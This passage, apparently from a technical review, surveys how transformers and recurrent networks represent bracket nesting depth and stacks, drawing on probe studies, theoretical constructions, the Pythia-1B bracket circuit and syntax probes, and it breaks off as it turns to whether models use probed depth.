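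The probes are also weak. They identified the depth on 53 to 57% of new tokens, well above the 9% expected by chance, but on at least 99% of the training tokens. Bassi and Tomar attribute this overfitting to the correlation between depth and particular bracket tokens. They nevertheless describe depth as computable from the token itself, which is wrong in general because the same `(` can open the first level or the tenth. Their synthetic strings also always close with `)`, whatever the opening bracket was.

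Replacing the top three directions with those from a token at a different depth reduced the probe's accuracy in Gemma-2-2B from 50% to 15%, while replacing random directions made almost no difference. This confirms that the probe relies on the top three directions. Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the replacement changes the model's predictions, so the study provides no evidence that the model uses these directions.

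Their results for Python indentation are more convincing. Indentation is also a nesting depth, though it is visible in the text as spaces at the start of each line. The probes identified the level on about 94% of new tokens in all three models. The averages spread over two or three dimensions, and in Qwen3-4B some attention heads rearranged them while keeping the levels in order. This is closer to the line-breaking mechanism than the bracket results are, but again there was no test of behaviour.

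A curve could still be useful for depth because it would let a head match one depth to another. In Hayakawa and Sato's construction, a closing bracket must attend to an earlier opening bracket whose depth is one higher than its own. A boundary head matches a count to a slightly larger line width, and a head that shifted a depth code by one level could similarly match a closing bracket to its partner. Bassi and Tomar measured how much heads distort the depth code and found very little distortion for brackets, but they did not look for such a shift.

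## Third view: attention looks up the open bracket and no stack is stored

If a head could match depths in this way, a transformer would not need to store a stack. To close a bracket, it would only need to attend to the latest unmatched opening bracket, whose vector is still available, and copy its type.

Unlike a stack, which must remove an item whenever a bracket closes, a lookup by depth can leave closed brackets in place. The top of the stack is always the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. For example, if the current depth is 2, the latest opening bracket that raised the depth to 2 must still be open. If it had closed, the depth would have dropped to 1, and a later opening bracket would have had to raise it to 2 again, so the first one wouldn't be the latest.

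Lookup also saves space in each vector. With 128 bracket types and a depth of 15, a full stack takes 105 bits. With lookup, each vector needs only 7 bits for its own bracket type and 4 for its depth, plus its position, but the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the sequence length.

Yao and colleagues used this idea in two constructions for Dyck-(k, D). One matches brackets in rounds, from the inside out, and the other uses depth to look up the open bracket.

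### Matching in rounds

The construction that works in rounds uses hard attention. Every token's vector contains its bracket type, whether it opens or closes, its position as a fraction of the string's length, and two bits that record whether it is matched and whether it is in error. It works as follows:

1. All brackets start as unmatched.
2. In each layer, one head copies the nearest unmatched token on the left and another copies the nearest unmatched token on the right. For the left-hand head, a token's score is its position, minus 1 if it is already matched. Matched tokens therefore never score above zero, and the nearest unmatched token scores highest.
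3. The feed-forward layer compares each opening bracket with the token on its right and each closing bracket with the token on its left. If one opens and the other closes, they are either a match or, if their types differ, an error. If both open or both close, nothing changes.
4. After D such layers, a final layer searches for any token that is unmatched or in error, and the model rejects the string if there is one.

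On `( [ ] { } )`, the first layer matches `[` with `]` and `{` with `}`. It leaves `(` unmatched because the nearest unmatched token to its right is `[`, another open bracket. The second layer ignores the inner brackets, which are already matched, and matches `(` with `)`. On `( [ ) ]`, the first layer compares `[` with `)` and records an error.

Yang and colleagues give a version for one bracket type and a maximum depth of 2, which they illustrate with `( ( ) ) ( ( ) ( ) )`. The first round compares only immediate neighbours and marks three adjacent pairs as matched. The second round matches the remaining brackets, `( ) ( )`. Each further level of nesting needs one more round. Extra bracket types need a larger code for each bracket but no more rounds.

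The depth limit therefore depends on the number of layers. A 16-layer model could check nesting only to depth 15 by this method. A language model that predicts the next token has a bigger problem, because its tokens can't attend to later ones. In `( [ ] )`, the vector at `[` can't record that `]` has arrived. When the model reaches `)`, the nearest bracket marked as unmatched is still `[`, the wrong partner.

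### Depth as an address

The construction that uses depth as an address needs attention only to earlier tokens. Its first layer uses uniform attention, as in the first view, to compute the depth divided by the position. The feed-forward layer and layer normalization then turn this ratio into a point on a circle, at the angle arctan(d / (D + 2 − d)) for depth d.

This spaces the depths much more evenly than the angle arctan(d) from the first view, because it uses the known limit D. For D = 10, neighbouring depths are 5 to 10 degrees apart.

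In the second layer, a head compares the current depth with the depth stored at each earlier token. The score of a token is

20D² × (similarity of the two depths) + (position as a fraction of the length) + (2 if the token opens a bracket).

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two points. It equals 1 if the depths are the same and is below 1 − 1/(10D²) otherwise, so a wrong depth lowers the score by more than 2 points. An opening bracket at the right depth scores above 20D² + 2, and every other token scores at most 20D² + 1. If several opening brackets have the right depth, the position term gives the latest one the highest score.

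On `( [ ] { } )` this gives:

| Position | Token | Depth before | Depth after | Opening bracket selected to check this token | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 0 | 1 | | `)` |
| 2 | `[` | 1 | 2 | | `]` |
| 3 | `]` | 2 | 1 | `[` at position 2 | `)` |
| 4 | `{` | 1 | 2 | | `}` |
| 5 | `}` | 2 | 1 | `{` at position 4 | `)` |
| 6 | `)` | 1 | 0 | `(` at position 1 | none |

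To check a closing bracket, the head attends to the most recent open bracket whose depth matches the depth just before the closing bracket. For `}` that depth is 2. Both `[` and `{` have depth 2, and the head attends to `{` because it comes later.

To predict the next closing bracket, the head looks for an opening bracket at the current depth. After `}` the depth is 1, and with D = 2 the matching bracket `(` scores 82.2. The next highest score is 80.8, for `}`, which is at the right depth but is a closing bracket. The opening bracket `{` is at the wrong depth and scores 74.2.

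The two constructions have these requirements:

| | Matching in rounds | Depth as an address |
|---|---|---|
| Layers to recognize a string | D + 1 | 3 |
| Layers to predict the next token | D | 2 |
| Numbers per token in each layer | order log k | order log k |
| Bits per number | order log n | order log n |
| Tokens that attention must see | earlier and later | earlier only |

The two-layer network's lookup head uses hard attention, although Yao and colleagues classify the network as a soft-attention one. Softmax can imitate this head if the scores are far apart, but the position term separates two candidates only slightly. In a string of 1,000 tokens, two opening brackets at the same depth can differ in score by as little as 0.002. To give the later one 100 times the weight of the earlier one, the model would have to multiply all the scores by about 2,300. The required factor grows with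 string length, so a trained model with fixed weights might find the right bracket in short strings but blend several candidates in long ones.

The lookup still needs a depth code at every token. That code could be a magnitude with a second channel, as it is here, or a curve in more dimensions, so the third view is compatible with either of the first two.

### Transformers trained on brackets

Yao and colleagues trained small transformers on 16 bounded Dyck languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. Transformers with two layers and at most 50 numbers per token reached over 99.9% accuracy on closing brackets in new strings no longer than those in training. An LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) with the same 50-number limit stayed below 80% on three of the languages with the most bracket types and the deepest nesting.

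We would expect this pattern if the transformers looked up brackets and the LSTM had to store the stack. But 50 ordinary floating-point numbers can easily hold a 105-bit stack, so the LSTM probably had trouble learning to use a dense code rather than too little space. The accuracies also don't show how the transformers solved the task.

The earliest direct evidence came from a 2020 study by Javid Ebrahimi, Dhruv Gelda and Wei Zhang of attention patterns in two-layer transformers trained on Dyck languages. According to Yao and colleagues, tokens in the second layer often put nearly all their attention on the opening bracket at the top of the stack, or on the start token if no bracket was open. The pattern became less regular as the nesting got deeper. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because the step from an average to an angle is hard to learn and to extend to unlimited depth.

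### A circuit that closes quotes

The clearest lookup circuit in a trained model closes strings in Python code. Gao and colleagues found it in one of their weight-sparse transformers, on a task in which the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward layer computes two values from each token's embedding. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
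2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first value as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

The nodes for these two values and for the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside the circuit at its average activation, the model still did the task almost perfectly.

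The circuit doesn't need to compute depth, because the task has one open string and no nesting. The head searches for "a token that opens a string", and nothing in the circuit as Gao and colleagues describe it would distinguish an open string from one that has already closed. It therefore shows how a bracket lookup could copy the opening token's type, but not how it could select the right token. The nested-list circuit from the first view, which they found in another model of the same kind, computes something like a depth but doesn't look anything up. Nobody has yet found a sparse model that combines depth and lookup as the two-layer construction does.

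### Bracket heads in a model trained on ordinary text

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found bracket-matching heads in a small model trained on ordinary text. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. To find out what a head does, they replaced its output with its average output and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most.

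For one head in the second layer, 98% of these tokens closed an earlier bracket, quotation mark or similar delimiter. For another head in that layer, 43% completed some kind of pair. That head specialized in split constructions such as "neither ... nor" and "most ... ever", which work like brackets made of words. Both heads attended mainly to the opening half of the pair.

The delimiter head seems to depend on a group of first-layer heads when brackets are nested. Wang and colleagues tested the delimiter head on artificial sentences with parentheses and again found that removing it sharply raised the loss. In a second test, they kept the head and replaced only the part of its input that came from the first-layer heads with an average. This raised the loss on nested parentheses, but by the end of training it had only a small effect on a single unnested pair.

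This division of labour fits the two-layer construction. If only one bracket is open and none has closed, a head can search for an opening bracket, as the quote circuit does. With nesting, it needs information from an earlier layer about which brackets are still open. But Wang and colleagues didn't determine what the first-layer heads contribute, so the heads may supply depth or some cruder cue. One of these heads matters for much the same closing delimiters as the second-layer head, but its attention is more spread out. Early in training it instead helped to complete common words, such as "transactions", and it took on its later role only after the model had learned simpler patterns.

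Wang and colleagues believe this was the first circuit for nested brackets that anyone had found in a transformer trained on natural language. (Ji and colleagues' bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, a much larger model, bears on the fourth view.)

### Many attention patterns solve the same task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) present the main challenge to the third view in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a model at a time, such as a single head's attention pattern. They show that a transformer can predict bounded Dyck strings correctly with almost any attention pattern, as long as it meets one condition.

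The theory covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. The condition is that the contributions of the opening and closing bracket in a matched pair must cancel exactly, because matched pairs should have no effect on later predictions. Suppose a string contains `( )` a thousand times in a row inside an open square bracket. If each pair adds even a small vector to the second layer's sum, the total from the thousand pairs far outweighs the contribution of the square bracket. Layer normalization then rescales the sum, which leaves almost no information about the square bracket, so with enough pairs the model must fail.

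Each contribution is an attention weight times a value vector. The value vectors don't depend on which token is attending, so the ratio between the two weights must not depend on it either. Since softmax weights are exponentials of the scores, this means that the difference between the two scores must be constant. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition:

(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W (q₁ − q₂) = 0.

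Here e_open and e_close are the first-layer vectors of a matched pair, q₁ and q₂ are those of any two closing brackets that might attend, and W combines the key and query maps. If every bracket contributes to the sum, the condition is necessary for optimal prediction at every length. With suitable embeddings and a suitable feed-forward network, it is also sufficient. A model trained on strings of length N can be slightly unbalanced, but the imbalance must shrink in proportion to 1/N.

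Uniform attention meets the condition trivially, because W is then zero. A model with uniform attention can still find the right bracket. Let v be the value vector of an opening bracket at a given level, and let its closing partner have the value −v. After `( [ ] { }`, the head adds up

v(round, 1) + v(square, 2) − v(square, 2) + v(curly, 2) − v(curly, 2) = v(round, 1).

Only the open bracket remains. If several brackets are open, the sum contains one vector for each, labelled with its type and level, and the feed-forward network has to compute which level is the top. This model stores the entire stack as a sum of vectors instead of looking anything up, so it uses the slot code of the fourth view.

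### Attention patterns in Wen and colleagues' experiments

To test whether training produces such solutions, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Their attention patterns often looked nothing like a stack and varied with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the positional encoding. Models with attention forced to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

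To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained each kind of model from 40 random starting points and ran all of the models on the same 16-bracket prefix. They then added up the squared differences between the attention weights of two models, averaged over pairs:

| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard training, no positional encoding | 2.27 |
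| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

The attention patterns of two models with standard training differed nearly as much as two random patterns, although both models solved the task. Models with a restricted first layer had much more similar patterns. Even so, most of the patterns that Wen and colleagues saw in these models did not pick out the top of the stack.

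The balance condition was a better guide to performance than how the attention patterns looked. Wen and colleagues penalized the model for changing its output when a string was preceded by a fully matched block. The penalty made the attention more balanced and raised accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 tokens.

These experiments refute the idea that a transformer trained on brackets must learn to look them up. They are weaker evidence about large models because the task is so small. Dyck-(2, 4) has only 31 possible stacks, and a vector with 50 entries can easily encode each one differently. Wen and colleagues' sufficient construction also has a feed-forward network whose width grows as k²D², while the length of the vectors in the lookup construction grows only as log k. With many bracket types and deep nesting, the lookup needs far fewer dimensions, and training may be more likely to produce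 it.

### Patterns that look meaningful but aren't

Attention to the top of the stack is not sufficient evidence of a lookup either, because the head's output may have no effect on the prediction. Wen and colleagues give an example with transformers trained to copy bracket strings, where the correct output at each position is the input token. In one four-layer model with more than 96% accuracy, several layers had tidy attention patterns, such as attending only to closing brackets. These patterns were irrelevant to copying, which the model could do by passing each token up the residual stream.

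Inspecting weights instead of attention doesn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues prove that setting selected weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can make it approximate any given smaller transformer. The same method can approximate two transformers with different functions while leaving the same values in a chosen weight matrix, so that matrix alone can't reveal what the model does.

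### How interventions could decide

Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that examine parts of a model in isolation, and say that it doesn't contradict research on complete circuits in specific models. If the attention pattern is ambiguous, researchers can change it and see what happens to the prediction.

Deleting the attention link from the current token to the most recent unclosed bracket can't distinguish a model that looks up that bracket from one that sums over all brackets. A model that looks it up should no longer predict the correct closing type, but a model that sums would also fail, because the deletion removes that bracket's vector from the sum.

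Removing the attention link to a bracket that has already closed would distinguish a lookup model from a summing model. After `( [ ] { }`, a lookup model gets its answer from `(` alone, so removing the link to `[` should make almost no difference. In a summing model, removing that link would leave nothing to cancel the vector for `]`, so the sum would be wrong.

By this standard, the quote circuit is well supported because Gao and colleagues identified what the head searches for and what it copies, and checked that the circuit was enough for the task. The evidence for the delimiter head is weaker. Wang and colleagues showed that the model needs the head and that the head mostly attends to the opening bracket, but they did not delete individual links.

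The result can also depend on how researchers remove a component. Wen and colleagues compare two 2019 studies that seem to disagree about heads with readable patterns. Olga Kovaleva and others switched off one head at a time, left the rest unchanged, and found that the most important heads were usually not the readable ones. Elena Voita and others instead retrained their model while pushing it to use fewer heads, and most of the remaining heads had a recognizable function. Retraining lets the remaining heads adapt, but it may also change what they do, so they are not necessarily evidence about the original model.

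For brackets, deleting attention links in an otherwise unchanged model avoids that difficulty. Sharma and colleagues (2026) did this by masking attention to the top of the stack. Their experiment gives direct evidence about whether models use the depth that a probe finds.

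## Fourth view: the stack is spread over many directions

A model that uses a lookup doesn't have to store the stack, but it needs an attention head that can pick one token out of thousands. Wen and colleagues' models with uniform attention had no such head but still closed brackets correctly, which is possible if each vector holds the whole stack as a sum. On the fourth view, the current token's vector in a large language model similarly contains one term for every open bracket, and these terms point in directions different enough for later layers to tell them apart.

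### Roles and fillers

The idea predates transformers. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes how a network can hold a string or a tree in a single vector. Adding up one vector per symbol loses the order, because `( [` and `[ (` have the same sum. Smolensky therefore divides a structure into roles (the places in it) and fillers (what occupies them), and gives each role and each filler its own vector. To put a filler in a role, he takes the tensor product of their vectors, multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. The sum of these products represents the whole structure.

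For a stack, the roles are the levels and the fillers are the bracket types. Suppose a round bracket is (1, 1) and a square bracket is (1, −1). The first entry records that a level is occupied, and the second records the type. Let level 1 be (0.6, 0.8) and level 2 be (−0.8, 0.6), which are perpendicular and have length 1. Each stack is then a list of four numbers:

| | Occupied × role | Type × role |
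|---|---|---|
| `(` at level 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| `[` at level 2 | −0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum for `( [` | −0.2, 1.4 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| Sum for `[ (` | −0.2, 1.4 | −1.4, −0.2 |

Every number in the sum mixes both levels, but each level can still be recovered. The top of `( [` can be read from the dot product of each pair with the vector for level 2. The first pair gives (−0.2 × −0.8) + (1.4 × 0.6) = 1, so the level is occupied. The second gives (1.4 × −0.8) + (0.2 × 0.6) = −1, so the bracket is square. The vector for level 1 gives 1 and 1, so that level is occupied by a round bracket.

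A stack can be read exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The roles needn't be perpendicular, but if they aren't, each level needs a separate reading vector. D levels need role vectors with at least D entries, and k types need k entries (one for occupancy and k − 1 for the type), so the code takes k × D dimensions. With four types, six levels take 24 dimensions and 100 levels take 400. Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so it has room for any stack in ordinary text, though it has much else to store.

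A model can also use more levels than its role vectors have entries. Reading one level then picks up part of every other level, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two levels' role vectors. Smolensky calculates that for random role vectors with N entries, these errors add up to the size of the correct answer at roughly √(πN/2) levels, which is about 13 for N = 100 and 40 for N = 1,000. This estimate is cautious because it ignores the errors' signs, and in practice many of them cancel. The code therefore has no fixed maximum depth, and each extra level only makes reading a little noisier.

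### Counting levels from the top or from the bottom

Smolensky numbers the positions from the top of the stack. A push moves every item down one place and adds the new one at the top, and a pop removes the top item and moves the rest back up. A fixed matrix can do each shift, whatever the stack contains. The top item is always in the same role, so a fixed linear map can read it.

This numbering suits a recurrent network, which updates one running vector. It is awkward for an attention head that sums over earlier tokens, because the value vector at a bracket's token stays the same while the bracket's distance from the top changes whenever another bracket opens or closes.

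Numbering from the bottom avoids this problem. An open bracket keeps its level until it closes, which is why matched pairs can cancel in the summing model of the third view. A closing bracket can cancel its partner without looking up the partner's type, because in a correct string the two types match. But the top of the stack is now at level 2 at one point in the string and level 5 at another, so no single linear map can read it. The model has to combine the stack code with the depth, which takes a feed-forward network or another attention step.

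### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The best evidence for a slot code in a general language model comes from Ji and colleagues, who traced how Pythia-1B closes brackets. They set the output of each of the 144 components to zero in turn. They also started from a heavily ablated model and restored components one by one until it recovered 80% of the original contrast, the difference in score between the correct closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one. With two bracket types, this took 13 components in the fully trained model.

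The researchers assigned 26 components to five stages after studying attention patterns, probes and the effects of components on one another. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Stage | Components | Job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward network and all eight heads of layer 0 | Encode the bracket's type and whether it opens or closes |
| 2 | Feed-forward networks of layers 1 to 5, and three heads in layers 1 and 2 | Update the stack |
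| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read the type of the bracket to be closed |
| 4 | Feed-forward network of layer 11 | Turn the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | Feed-forward networks of layers 13 to 15 | Adjust the final prediction |

The last three networks mostly make the right answer less likely. When Ji and colleagues deleted the part of any one network's output that favours particular closing brackets, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

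To describe what the second stage writes, they fitted the residual stream at each layer with a sum over stack levels, counted from the bottom:

stack part = b + Σᵢ (oᵢ + eᵢ,ₜ₍ᵢ₎).

Here b is a constant vector, oᵢ records that level i is occupied, and eᵢ,ₜ₍ᵢ₎ is the offset for the bracket type t(i) at that level. The offsets of the four types sum to zero at each level. For `( [` the sum is b + o₁ + e₁,round + o₂ + e₂,square. This is the same division into occupancy and type as in the worked example, except that the vectors are learned in training. With six levels and four types, the fitted vectors span 24 dimensions.

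Ji and colleagues then deleted these 24 directions from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage. On 384 new strings, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The contrast, which compares only closing brackets, fell to 37% of its original value, so the model predicting more opening brackets cannot fully explain the damage.

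Most of the drop came from removing the code in several places at once. Removing it from the layer 3 feed-forward network alone caused a drop of 18.7 points, compared with only 2.5 for layer 1 alone and none for layer 2 alone.

A complementary test kept the directions thought to be important and deleted the rest. When Ji and colleagues limited 24 components to directions for the token, the stack, the position and the answer, the model retained 76% of its contrast. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because the model retained 90% when they instead kept the directions that captured the most variance (128 for each feed-forward network and 64 for each head), which were chosen without regard to stacks.

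### Does the code hold the whole stack?

The removal test shows that Pythia-1B needs these directions, but they carry the type of the top bracket as well as the types below it, so a model that stored only the top bracket's type would also fail without them.

Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 5 for each of the bottom four levels, to predict which bracket was at that level just before the current token changed the stack. They then tested each probe with and without the stack directions.

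The last column below gives a simple baseline for these results. Level 1 is the top of the stack at 37% of the positions where it is occupied. A probe that always reported the type at the top of the stack would be right at all of these positions and, if the four types are equally common, at a quarter of the others, which makes 53% overall.

| Level from the bottom | Original model | Stack directions deleted | Random directions deleted | Knowing only the top |
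|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 45.2% | 79.2% | 53% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% | 55% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.0% | 56% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 49.0% | |

Level 1 is far above the benchmark, so the vectors must often record the bottom bracket even when others are open above it. Levels 2 and 3 are barely above the benchmark. The vectors may still store these levels in part, since the model doesn't always know the top bracket, but the results can be explained without this. The evidence therefore supports a stack code with a clear bottom level and uncertain middle levels, rather than a complete copy.

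A more decisive experiment would change only the code for a lower level of the stack and then close the brackets above it. If the model then closed that level with the new bracket type, it would be reading the stored stack, but if it used the original type, it would be getting the answer from the earlier tokens.

The circuit gets at least some of its answer by looking up earlier tokens. The head in layer 14 often attends to the matching opening bracket, which it finds mainly by content. When Ji and colleagues computed the head's attention without the part that depends on position, it selected the matching bracket almost as often (15.3% of cases, against 17.6% with both parts). With only the positional part, it almost never selected that bracket.

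They also replaced the matching bracket's key with the key from the same position in another string, where a different type of bracket opened. The head's attention to that position fell from 18.3% to 6.3%. The other string also had different brackets before that position, so the head may be matching on a type, a depth or a whole stack. In any of these cases, the early layers' stack code could serve as the address for a later lookup, and the third and fourth views would describe two parts of one mechanism.

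### Synthetic strings and natural text

All these results come from one model, and Ji and colleagues identified the circuit only on synthetic strings. When they deleted the same stack directions at 177 closing brackets in natural contexts, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 58.2%. The directions therefore matter outside the synthetic task, though less than on synthetic strings of the same length, where accuracy fell from 60.1% to 20.9%.

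The model may also rely on other mechanisms in natural text. When Ji and colleagues replaced the outputs of the eight heads in layer 0 with their averages at each position, the contrast fell by 4% on synthetic strings but by 13% on natural text. These heads seem to supply more passage-specific information in natural text.

The stack fit explains only 8% to 13% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. This is consistent with the fourth view, because a language model's vectors encode much more than brackets, and a direction with little variance can still have a large effect.

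### What a probe finds before training

Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints, which let Ji and colleagues follow the probes through training. They compared two quantities at layer 2 on strings with two bracket types:

| Quantity | R² before training | R² at step 2,000 | R² at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | 0.864 | | |
| Distance to the matching opening bracket | 0.034 | 0.558 | 0.684 |

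A probe can thus read depth quite well from a network with random weights. The first view suggests a reason. The scores in an untrained attention head are nearly equal, so its output is close to the uniform average, which contains the depth divided by the length.

The distance to the matching bracket is different, because the model has to compute which earlier bracket is still open. A linear probe can recover almost nothing about this distance from the random network, so its score after training reflects something the model learned. The contrast is weaker with four bracket types, where the probe's R² was already 0.226 before training and rose to 0.589.

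Any probe for nesting needs this comparison with an untrained model. This includes the probes for individual stack levels, because randomly initialized attention heads also mix the embeddings of earlier brackets into each token's vector.

### Trees as distances and directions

Sentences have nested structure without visible brackets, and linguists often draw it as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", the tree links "cats" to "chase" as its subject, although "cities" is closer to the verb.

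In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, a linear map that projects word vectors into a smaller space. They trained it to make the squared distance between two words match the number of links between them in the sentence's parse tree. A word's depth is its number of links from the root, so in this space it is the squared distance from the root to the word.

Pythagoras's theorem explains the square. If each link is a step of length 1 and all the steps are perpendicular, a path of n links has squared length n. The same is true of a slot code with perpendicular levels, up to a constant factor. In the worked example, each bracket adds 2 to the squared length of the vector, so the four numbers for `( [` have a squared length of 0.04 + 1.96 + 1.96 + 0.04 = 4. The squared length of such a code can therefore grow steadily with depth, even though no single direction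 represents depth by its magnitude.

The structural probe doesn't show which of two linked words depends on the other, or in what way. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances. The polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) also uses the direction of the difference between the vectors of two linked words. It is trained to make these differences parallel for links of the same type, such as verb and subject, and perpendicular for links of different types.

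They fitted the probe on almost 12,000 annotated English sentences and tested how well the angle between two links showed whether they were of the same type:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Original activations, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained language model | 50% |

An AUC of 50% is chance. A linear probe therefore can't find the types of grammatical links in an untrained network, although it can find bracket depth.

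Finding the complete tree is harder. At layer 16, the polar probe correctly identified a link's partner, direction and type together 62.9% of the time in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. It reached 70.2% in BERT-large, an older model whose tokens can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. In Llama, the probe worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the model has.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested nested sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause were arranged almost the same way in the probe's space with or without the nested material, and the directions for each link type were similar at every level of nesting.

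Unlike a slot code, which gives each level its own directions, the polar code reuses a direction whenever the same type of link recurs. This saves space but conflicts with the distance rule when the same type of link occurs twice along a path. Two parallel steps of length 1 have a combined squared length of 4, but the tree distance is 2. A model therefore can't satisfy the distance and direction rules exactly when the same kind of nesting repeats, so it needs another way to separate the levels.

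The tree is also spread over the vectors of many words, because each link is a difference between two of them. The polar probe therefore supports the claim that models represent nested structure geometrically in many dimensions, but not the stronger claim that one vector holds the whole structure. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested only English, and they trained the probe on trees that linguists had drawn, so it couldn't have discovered a different structure that the model might use.

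### How parse-tree variables appear during training

Researchers can use artificial grammars to follow such a representation as it forms. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has three levels of rules, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three others. This allows 1,872 tree shapes, and the models are never given the tree.

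Short stretches of a sentence are often ambiguous. The tokens a, b, c may form one phrase, or b and c may form a separate phrase that follows a. The inside–outside algorithm is the standard way to resolve this. It first works upwards from the tokens, calculating how likely each stretch is to come from each hidden symbol, then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out phrases that don't fit.

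The transformers' loss fell in distinct stages, and Parley could calculate the expected loss at each stage in advance. At first the models used only the last few tokens and confused phrases of two with phrases of three. Each later stage began when a linear probe could first identify another hidden symbol, starting with the symbols for small phrases and moving up the tree to those for larger ones. The probe read each symbol from the last token of its phrase, which is the first position where a model that can't look ahead has all the information.

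In models with 6 and 12 layers, the highest symbol tested became readable around the middle layer, and the prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the network. This division resembles the upward and downward passes of the algorithm. It depended on the variety of trees in training. Models trained on a single tree shape improved their predictions layer by layer from the start. Three layers were enough for that simpler task, but Parley could not get a three-layer model to reach the best possible loss with varying trees.

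The results support the claim that transformers build explicit information about nested structure when it helps them predict. They don't favour a slot code over the alternatives, because Parley did not study how the vectors encode the symbols. Each symbol was also readable at the end of its own phrase, which is compatible with the model leaving it there for attention to find later.

### Storage by scale in recurrent networks

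A network can store several items without giving each its own directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks, not transformers. The networks read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30 symbols, and then had to repeat them from a single vector.

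The smallest networks used the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurred and recorded its position by scale. With two bracket types, this works even in one dimension. Let a round bracket be +1 and a square bracket −1, and divide the scale by three at each step. The sequence `( [ (` becomes 1 − 1/3 + 1/9 = 0.78. This is positive, so the first bracket is round. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.22, so the second is square. Adding 1/3 leaves 0.11, so the third is round. Csordás and colleagues compare removing one symbol at a time in this way to peeling an onion.

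To find out which code each network used, they tried to replace one or more tokens in the stored vector and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence exactly:

| Size of vector | Separate directions for each position | Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | Same directions at different scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
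| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks switched to separate directions when they had enough dimensions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to keep apart in 64 dimensions, while storage by scale needs only 30 directions. The last column shows that edits by scale worked well even in large networks that had separate directions, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network uses only the code the researchers assumed.

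Ordinary linear probes could not recover the sequences from the small networks. The networks succeed because they output the item with the largest scale, receive it as their next input, and can then remove it. This code would suit a stack whose top item had the largest scale, since a closing bracket identifies the item to remove. Csordás and colleagues think transformers might learn something similar but did not test any.

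The slot code in Pythia-1B slightly resembles it. Ji and colleagues fitted a separate set of strings nested up to 15 deep. They found that the four type offsets formed nearly the same shape at every level, but were 6.15 times as large at level 15 as at level 1. Ten directions captured 95% of the squared size of all the fitted vectors, whereas 15 fully separate levels would need 60.

The levels therefore seem to share directions, but scale alone can't separate them. Peeling works only if each item outweighs all the smaller ones together, so the scale must at least double from one level to the next. In Pythia it grows by an average of only 14%. This growth may instead reflect how strongly the model represents the top bracket. In strings nested at most 15 deep, a bracket at level 15 is always the top one, while a bracket at level 1 usually lies beneath others. The larger vectors also have the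 most influence on the 95% figure, so the ten directions may describe the upper levels much better than the lower ones.

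## Is the depth that a probe finds used by the model?

Under either view, a model can use the nesting depth. Depth determines whether the string may end, a lookup can use it as an address, and a model with a slot code numbered from the bottom needs it to find the top level. So it is surprising that two studies that removed depth from small bracket models got opposite results.

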